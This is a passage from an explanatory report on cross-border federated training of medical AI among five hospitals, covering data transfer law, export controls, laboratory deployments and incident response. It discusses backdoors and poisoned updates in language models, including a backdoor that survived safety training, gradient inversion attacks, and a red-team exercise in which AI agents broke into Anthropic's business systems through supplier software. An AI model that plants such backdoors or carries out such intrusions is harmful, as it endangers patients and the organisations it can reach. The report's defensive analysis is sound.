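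The thresholds in the rule that matter most to hospitals are health data on more than 10,000 US persons, or genomic data on more than 100, within 12 months (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). Under *§ 202.205*, reproduced by CustomsMobile, transactions between the same two parties count together. If D sent E health data on 1,000 new patients a month, it would cross the 10,000-person threshold in the eleventh month.

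Above the threshold, D may not sell or license the data to an organisation in a country of concern, and may give a supplier there access only under prescribed security measures. If D sells or licenses data to a hospital in another country, such as B, the contract must forbid B to sell or license it on to an organisation in a country of concern. The ban covers sales, licences and similar commercial deals, so an unpaid research partnership may fall outside it, but payment in another form could bring the partnership within the ban. The Department of Justice (2025) warns that the prohibition on evading the rule or causing a violation also applies to people outside the United States.

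China restricts data transfers to every other country. Under provisions that took effect in March 2024, E needs an official standard contract or a certification before it sends sensitive personal information abroad, including health data. If it has sent such data on 10,000 or more people since 1 January of the current year, it needs a government security assessment. Sending anything the authorities classify as "important data" also requires an assessment, regardless of how many people it covers.

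| | EU | US bulk data rule | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest amount of health data covered | One person's | More than 10,000 people's in 12 months | One person's, with some exceptions |
| Destinations | All countries outside the European Economic Area | Six countries of concern | All countries |
| Are anonymised data covered? | No | Yes | No |
| Main ways to comply | Adequacy decision, or contract and legal assessment | Avoid banned deals; secure permitted ones | Contract or certification; government assessment for larger transfers |

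A careful hospital could still break the law by overlooking the third row. If it removes names and dates until nobody could identify the patients, the data falls outside the GDPR. But the American rule still applies to anonymised or encrypted data, because of concern that a foreign government could combine large datasets and identify people anyway.

### Are updates and trained weights personal data?

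Federated learning keeps X-rays and notes at the hospitals, but the transfer rules still apply to the model updates if those count as personal data. Every upload from B to an aggregator in the United States would then be a transfer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, considered this question with Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). The paper advises participants not to assume that updates are anonymous, and to assess before they start whether anyone could use the updates to extract information about a person whose data was used in training. The risk depends on the system, and in most cases reconstruction may not be possible. The paper is a technical description and does not set out the Supervisor's official policy.

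In the United Kingdom, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) recommends a similar assessment. C should consider an attacker who sees gradients, one participant's update or the changes in the model over time.

For trained models, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives a more precise test. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract the data of any person in the training set directly from the weights is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that somebody could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time required and the technology available.

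This test is stricter than the measures used in most experiments on privacy attacks. A low average rate of recovery would not satisfy it if one patient with a rare disease could still be identified. Whether updates count as anonymous can also change as attacks improve. In October 2026 the hospitals might have had good reason to believe that an average of several participants' updates was anonymous, but in November Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from such averages. Their attack has limits, but a regulator could reasonably expect the hospitals to test for it.

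In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Secure aggregation could therefore help the hospitals argue that their updates are anonymous to the aggregator. This would be much harder to argue for a single update from a few referral notes.

A and B would be prudent to treat their updates as personal data, at least when they train on notes. This requires contracts and legal assessments, which take time, but a hospital that shares its updates because it wrongly assumes they are anonymous cannot get them back.

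The finished model needs its own assessment. The EDPB notes that a regulator might reach different conclusions about a published model and one that few people can access, so the hospitals may be able to share a model among themselves that they could not safely publish. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, but still applies to every new X-ray and note that a doctor enters.

The hospitals also have to consider the model they downloaded at the start. If it contains personal data, the EDPB expects an organisation using it to check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. As with poisoning, the hospitals may struggle to do this if the developer kept poor records.

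The American rule takes a different approach to models. CustomsMobile's *§ 202.301* gives the example of a developer that sells access to a chatbot that can reproduce the American health data in its training set. The customers include the developer's parent company in a country of concern. The regulation treats this as a prohibited transfer of the data if the developer knew, or should have known, that customers could extract them. Both publishing test results on memorisation and failing to test for it could therefore have legal consequences for D.

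### Where the hospitals could put the aggregator

Which country hosts the aggregator looks like the main legal decision, and France has clear advantages. Updates from A and B would stay in the EU. C could send its updates there because the United Kingdom recognises EU countries as adequate. France is also not a country of concern under the American rule. E would still have to meet China's requirements for sending data abroad.

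But after every round the aggregator sends the new model back to all five hospitals, including D and E. If that model contains personal data, sending it to China is a transfer under the GDPR, and A and B would have to show that Chinese law does not prevent E from protecting the data. D would have to consider whether its arrangement with E amounts to licensing American health data. Moving the aggregator to another country would change where the hospitals send their updates but would not solve these problems.

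The hospitals could reduce them by adding differential privacy before the model leaves France. A strong privacy guarantee would support a claim that the model is anonymous under European law. The American example might also no longer apply, because it depends on customers being able to obtain the training data. But the earlier calculations showed that enough noise to protect five small hospitals could ruin a large model. The hospitals could instead train without E, which would avoid much of the legal work, but the model would then learn nothing from E's miners.

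The company that runs the server matters too, whatever country the hospitals choose. The CLOUD Act would still apply to a server in France if an American company owned it. If the hospitals treat updates as sensitive, a French university hospital or a company without American operations would be a safer operator.

### When keeping data apart makes attacks harder to find

Keeping records in their home countries has security benefits. An intruder who breaks into E gets only E's X-rays, and an order against one hospital's host does not reach the other hospitals' records. Fewer companies have copies, so fewer employees can misuse them.

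It also prevents some of the best checks on integrity because, as the AEPD paper points out, nobody can compare the hospitals' raw data. This matters most for the kind of backdoor that Clarke and colleagues studied, which may become active only once clean data from other sources are added. Hospitals in one country might be able to give a trusted inspector access to all the notes for a day. Under five sets of transfer rules, even this could take months to arrange.

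The AEPD paper suggests that the aggregator instead request statistics about each hospital's data or test whether each hospital's model improves the joint one. Testing each hospital's model conflicts with secure aggregation, and neither check would reliably reveal a backdoor.

Incident logs are similarly difficult to share across borders. Suppose a malicious update arrives from E, and D finds an unfamiliar login on the same night. To learn whether one intruder was responsible for both, investigators would need logs from both hospitals, including account names, internet addresses and perhaps parts of prompts. Many of these entries are personal data. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to use such data, but that does not by itself permit sending it to another country. E would also need approval from the Chinese government before giving its logs to American police.

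The law usually allows the hospitals to exchange hashes of malicious files, times of attacks and descriptions of methods that contain no personal data. They can also agree on log-sharing contracts before an incident, so that lawyers don't have to draft them during an attack.

### When a government withdraws the model

Export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that may leave a country, can interrupt a service even if the hospitals have broken no law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July.

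The interruption lasted about 19 days, so a hospital that relied on one of those models could have had at most 94.8% availability that year, however reliable the host's machines were. A typical promise of 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of interruption a year. A second host in another country would not have helped if it offered the same model.

The order is hard to plan for because American policy on advanced models is unclear. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their top models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis nevertheless concludes that the framework works like a licensing system. A small diagnostic model is an unlikely target, but a hospital might also use a leading general model to summarise notes or check a diagnosis.

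China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying listed models on machines abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

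The draft would therefore favour the arrangement that exposes the most patient data. If a listed Chinese model were available only through its developer's own service, B could use it by sending X-rays and notes to the developer, but might be unable to get a copy to run in France. If the model's weights were published, B could download them and run the model in France without sending patient data to the developer. Neither government could then switch off B's copy remotely, although B might later be unable to get new versions or security fixes.

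## Operating, auditing and repairing a system that no single organisation controls

If the five hospitals find a lawful way to train together, they have to keep the system running for years. Software changes, staff leave, and a fault may go unnoticed for months after the update that caused it. US Department of Energy laboratories have already trained language models together across several sites, and their experience shows some of what goes wrong.

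### Two training runs at American national laboratories

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. Three nuclear-security laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, built the first system so they could train one model on data that is not allowed to leave the site that holds it. The system uses federated learning with a central server, so only the model's weights travel between sites. Each laboratory opens its own encrypted connection to the server, so no laboratory has to accept connections from outside.

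The laboratories tested the system on public research papers, which they split evenly. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, on AMD processors at Livermore and NVIDIA processors at the other two sites. For the 8-billion-weight model, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 32. The laboratories have since used the system on proprietary data and on classified machines, including El Capitan, the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026. The paper reports the speed of this training but not the quality of the joint model.

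The second run did measure quality. It linked four supercomputers: Aurora and Polaris at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Perlmutter at Berkeley. The run used more than 1,700 graphics processors from three makers to fine-tune LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, on chemistry questions. Each site had different kinds of question, such as reactions at Aurora and the properties of molecules at Polaris. Over eight rounds, the joint model's loss on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37 (a fall in perplexity from 4.0 to 1.4). The joint model consistently did better than the models each site trained alone.

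This is closer to the hospitals' situation because the sites held different data. But the data were public and the paper reports no real or simulated attack, so the run is evidence that such training works but not that it is secure.

### Memory, restarts and the slowest site

The laboratories first ran short of memory for combining the updates. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues put one copy of the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes. (They give the precision as 32 bits per weight, but a copy would then take 280 gigabytes. Their figure fits 16 bits.) Holding three laboratories' copies and their average at once would take about 520 gigabytes, and the laboratories were using login nodes, machines that many people share to submit jobs. The researchers and the software's developers solved the problem by compressing the weights, sending them without converting them to another format,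 and streaming them from files.

The longer a run lasts, the more likely something is to fail, so the software has to save its state regularly. Otherwise one crash can force every site to start over.

Waiting for the slowest site remains the largest problem. The four facilities reserved 64 machines each for the same hours, which is unusual. Jobs normally wait in each facility's queue, and in a smaller trial without reservations the waits varied unpredictably and could account for most of the time taken. FedQueue takes these waits into account when it combines updates. In a simulation that replayed recorded waits on one machine, it reached a target accuracy 60% faster than four other methods and had a 20% better final loss.

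The aggregator could instead accept each update as it arrives. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues consider this the most important unsolved systems problem in the field. Accepting updates this way would also complicate the defences described earlier. Secure aggregation needs an agreed group in each round, and a rule that compares updates might flag a late one as malicious because the hospital calculated it from an old model.

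The laboratories rely mainly on keeping the data in place and on reviews before release. Researchers have tested differential privacy only in controlled settings, not in deployments of this size. No one has established how much the shared weights reveal at this scale, or shown that a leak could be traced to the site responsible.

### Partners without a common owner

The laboratories also have an advantage over the hospitals because they all belong to one government department and share a security model, a way of allocating computer time and, often, the same software.

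Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues compare them with cloud-based projects that handle health data, including NeuroFL, the Ontario Brain Institute's platform for brain research. Running the aggregator on a larger rented machine solves the memory problem, but participants still drop in and out, and each round has to wait for the least available one. If each of the five hospitals were reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be reachable only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

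The worst delays in these projects came from contracts, procurement and legal approval. Researchers who want to use data and the staff responsible for it also have different incentives, so people tend to share with colleagues they know, regardless of official policy. This may be one reason there are so few working cross-border examples.

The paper adapts a checklist of five areas in which a group should be able to show evidence before it adds more sites. If there is a gap in any area, the group should plan how to fix it or delay expanding. The last column applies the checklist to the hospitals.

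| Area | What the group should be able to show | Example for the five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and value | A narrow question, suitable data at each site and an agreed measure of success | The joint model must miss fewer tumours than each hospital's own model |
| Agreements and approvals | Who is accountable and how decisions are made | Who may halt training if one hospital is under suspicion |
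| Data fitness | Consistent, checked and versioned data | All five record "pneumonia" only for confirmed cases |
| Risk and justification | Defences that match stated threats | Why the group hides individual updates, or why it does not |
| Running and recovery | Monitoring, restarts and repeatable results | A rehearsed return to last month's model |

The third row is easy to underestimate. Two hospitals can use the same field name and format for data with different meanings, and a software check on the format would not detect the difference.

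### Deciding whether to run someone else's code

In joint training, each hospital runs someone else's code on a machine that can read its patients' records. The flaw in MONAI's client, which let a configuration load any code, is one example of the risk.

Each of the five hospitals could review every program itself and keep full control, but ten releases a year would mean 50 reviews, and the least experienced team might miss what the others found. A single central reviewer would do only ten reviews a year, but every hospital would have to wait for that reviewer, and an attacker who deceived the reviewer would get into all five.

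Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues favour a system of signed reviews. The publisher and independent reviewers sign each release, a hub distributes it with the signatures, and each hospital decides whose signatures it trusts. Hospital B might require signatures from the publisher and two reviewers from a list of four, with at least one of the two based outside the publisher's country. With two reviews per release, the group would need 20 reviews a year, and an attacker would have to deceive both reviewers.

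A signature proves that a reviewer approved a program, but not that the review was thorough. Two reviewers who use the same scanning tool may miss the same flaw. The signatures also have to cover configuration files, or a flaw like MONAI's could bypass the signature check. An urgent fix needs new signatures, so if reviews take a week, the hospitals may run the flawed version until then. The field has no shared standards yet for the signatures or for writing down each site's policy.

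Even if the code is safe, the person who starts a job may have no right to run it. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) proposes that every request carry a signed permission that specifies the operation, its scope and the dates on which it is valid. The hospital's own computer checks the permission without consulting a central service. If the dates matched those of the ethics approval, the check would stop a hospital whose approval had expired. A permission to train would not include permission to export scores or predictions. Fenoglio and Treleaven have tried the system only in a small demonstration with handwritten digits, and it checks only authority, so it would accept a poisoned update from a hospital with a valid permission.

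### A poisoned contribution comes to light

Suppose an intruder controlled E's training computer in March, during rounds 40 to 45 of 100, and planted a backdoor. In September a radiologist at B notices that the model has missed tumours in several patients whose notes contain the same phrase.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper about banks, explains why such faults can last so long. Banks usually monitor for outages, but a faulty model keeps answering on time and in the right format, so the monitoring detects no problem. Shelby recommends tracking how the inputs change and how accurate the outputs are, and deciding in advance how much error counts as a failure. This would catch gradual decline but would probably miss a backdoor that affects one patient in 1,000, so the hospitals would also need an easy way for doctors to report odd results.

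An investigator would then need records from several organisations:

| Who | What they may have kept |
|---|---|
| Each hospital | Its own training records, logins, software versions and the updates it sent |
| Aggregator | Who took part in each round and when, the model after each round, and individual updates if the group did not hide them |
| Cloud company | Which model file it ran, and possibly the prompts and answers |
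| Supplier of the starting model | The original weights and, with luck, a record of the training data |

Nobody can see all of these logs, and legal limits on sending them abroad slow down combining them. Fenoglio and Treleaven add that policies change and logs may be incomplete, so it can be hard to establish afterwards why a system allowed an operation and who could have stopped it. Their signed permissions would help, because the hospital would record exactly which permission it checked.

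Logs can also reveal too much. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues point out that an audit log used to prove compliance to a reviewer becomes a leak if somebody copies it into a general analytics system. They suggest writing down six things for each privacy claim: what it protects, from whom, through which channel, what people may still learn, what guarantee applies and what evidence supports it. For a shared incident log, the hospitals might agree to let investigators see the time of each login at E but not the names of its staff.

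### Finding the round and the hospital

The finished model does not show who contributed what. Hopkins and colleagues compare it to a blended soup, because different combinations of contributions can produce models that behave the same way. The hospitals therefore need the saved models, or checkpoints, from earlier rounds.

With a checkpoint from every round and the suspicious phrase, the hospitals can search 100 rounds in at most seven tests. They first test the model from round 50. If the backdoor is there, they test round 25, and otherwise round 75, and they continue halving the range. This finds the round in which the backdoor became noticeable, which may be well after it began, as in the peer-to-peer experiment described earlier.

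If the aggregator kept the individual updates, it can recalculate the suspect rounds five times, leaving out a different hospital each time. If the backdoor weakens only when E is left out, E is probably its source. The test does not show whether an employee, an intruder or a batch of bad records was responsible, but E's own logs and provenance records might.

If the hospitals used secure aggregation, they can identify the training round but not the hospital responsible. In principle, if enough of the other hospitals handed over their shares of hospital E's secret key, the aggregator could unmask E's old messages. This works only if everyone has kept the shares and messages for months, and an intruder or a court could then use them too. The standard protocol forbids this unmasking, so the hospitals would have to decide before training whether they want the option.

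Watermarks can be used to trace who leaked a model. TraMark gives each participant a copy with its own hidden behaviour, so that anyone who finds a leaked copy can identify its source by querying it. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues report near-perfect tracing with little loss of accuracy, but they tested it with only ten participants and a small image dataset. Because no two watermarked copies would match, the hospitals could no longer compare hashes to detect a doctored model.

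### Rolling back, retraining and removing one hospital's influence

The safest repair is to return to the model from round 39 and train again from there. Storing a checkpoint from every round is inexpensive. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, so 100 rounds take 1.4 terabytes. Keeping all five hospitals' updates as well would add 7 terabytes, which is still inexpensive, but a thief who stole them could try to reconstruct the training data with gradient inversion.

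Rolling back discards 61 rounds, including the honest hospitals' work. Deleting E's updates from the record and averaging the rest again gives a different result, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose each hospital's records favour a certain value, and local training moves the weight halfway towards it. A to D favour 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, and E's poisoned records favour 9.0. The weight starts at 3.0.

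| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with E's poisoned records | 4.44 | 5.16 |
| Deleting E's updates afterwards | 4.05 | 4.38 |
| Retraining without E | 4.05 | 4.58 |

In round 2, the honest hospitals sent smaller updates than they would have without E, because E had already pushed the weight up. Deleting E's updates leaves the honest hospitals' updates too small. Over 61 rounds and billions of weights, such errors could add up, and nobody can tell how large they are without retraining.

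Federated unlearning methods are meant to approximate the retrained model with less work, for example by having the remaining hospitals train a little more to correct their old updates. Any method that starts by subtracting E's updates requires a copy of them. With secure aggregation, the aggregator in this example has only the totals, 7.2 and 3.6. E could supply its own copies, but those may be false if an intruder controlled its computer.

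The hospitals could also keep the model and try to train the backdoor away, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, a little further training nearly removed Zhu and colleagues' advertising backdoor, but the one that Ersoy and colleagues built still worked on most prompts after safety training. Ordinary training corrects a general error such as the one in the table because every honest record moves the weight back towards its correct value, but records without the trigger may not weaken a backdoor.

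For a diagnostic model, retraining from round 39 is worth the delay. E can rejoin once it has cleaned its computer and checked its records.

Even then, the repair reaches only the copies that the hospitals control. The cloud company has to replace its file, and anyone who built another model on the poisoned one has to repeat that work. Hopkins and colleagues call this problem dispersed control.

### Who has to be told

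Doctors at all five hospitals need to know at once, so that they can stop using the model and recheck the X-rays it has read since March. Any legal duty to report the incident depends partly on what the intruder did. If the intruder altered E's updates but read no patient records, rules on data breaches may not apply, although rules on medical devices might. If the intruder read records, the deadlines can be short. The GDPR normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its regulator.

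Banks have clearer duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. According to Shelby, the Act requires financial firms to classify and report computer incidents, and it covers AI systems that support a financial service.

Deadlines are harder to meet when the fault lies with a supplier, because the customer has to wait for the supplier to find, investigate and report it. A break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how long this can take.

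### A break-in through a supplier's software

The security start-up Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under a programme for outside researchers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through ordinary third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

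Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of business systems, but said that nobody had reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

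The agents did reach some customer information. Seo and Choi (2026), in the Korean article *Data from about 100 Korean business accounts leaked from Anthropic*, report that it included names, email addresses, account numbers and spending figures. Anthropic says the intrusion took place on 8 October, and that it noticed this and cut off access on 10 October. Cathedral confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data.

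Anthropic told South Korea's privacy regulator about the leak on 31 October and its business customers on 7 November. Seo and Choi's follow-up, *Anthropic reported leak 21 days after noticing it* (2026), compares the delays of 21 and 28 days with the 72 hours that Korean law allows for each notification. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November, and each violation could bring a fine of up to 30 million won. Anthropic did not answer the reporters' questions. It may have a defence, because the 72 hours start when a company learns that personal data have leaked, which can be later than when it notices an intruder.

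Even then, some customers could not say whether the leak affected them. Choi (2026), in *Claude's business customers anxious after Anthropic account leak*, reports that Samsung SDS, which provides Claude to about 70,000 employees of Samsung companies, and LG CNS both said they could not confirm either way, though one Korean retailer had confirmed it was not on the list. An employee of another customer was worried about phishing emails. Phishing is a risk for the hospitals too, because an attacker who tricked an administrator at E into giving up a password could send poisoned updates under E's name.

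As of late October, nobody had named the vendors or the flaws that the agents used, so the vendors' other customers could not check whether they had the same flaws.

### When all five hospitals share a supplier

A flaw in shared software also undermines the rules that limit one participant's influence, because those rules depend on participants failing independently. With five hospitals, the median can tolerate two Byzantine participants. If, for illustration, each hospital had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of three or more being compromised at once would be about one in 100,000. But if all five run the same training program, and that program has a 1% chance of containing malicious code, the chance that all five are compromised together is at least 1%, about 1,000 times as high.

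Changing suppliers may not help, because two hospitals with different federated learning systems might both run MONAI's client and so share its flaws. Shelby similarly argues that when banks rely on the same few AI companies, a single bank cannot see how many others share its supplier, or remove the shared risk through its own controls. British law therefore lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, so that regulators can supervise them directly.

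The hospitals can reduce the risk by staggering updates. If A and B install a release first and the other three wait a week, a malicious version would at first affect only two hospitals, which the median can tolerate. Those three would also get security fixes a week late, so the group might skip the delay when attackers are already exploiting a known flaw.

Shelby also advises firms to sort their AI suppliers by how important each is and how easily they could replace it, and to rehearse working without those they cannot replace. For the hospitals, that means having radiologists occasionally read X-rays without the model, and keeping enough radiologists to do it.
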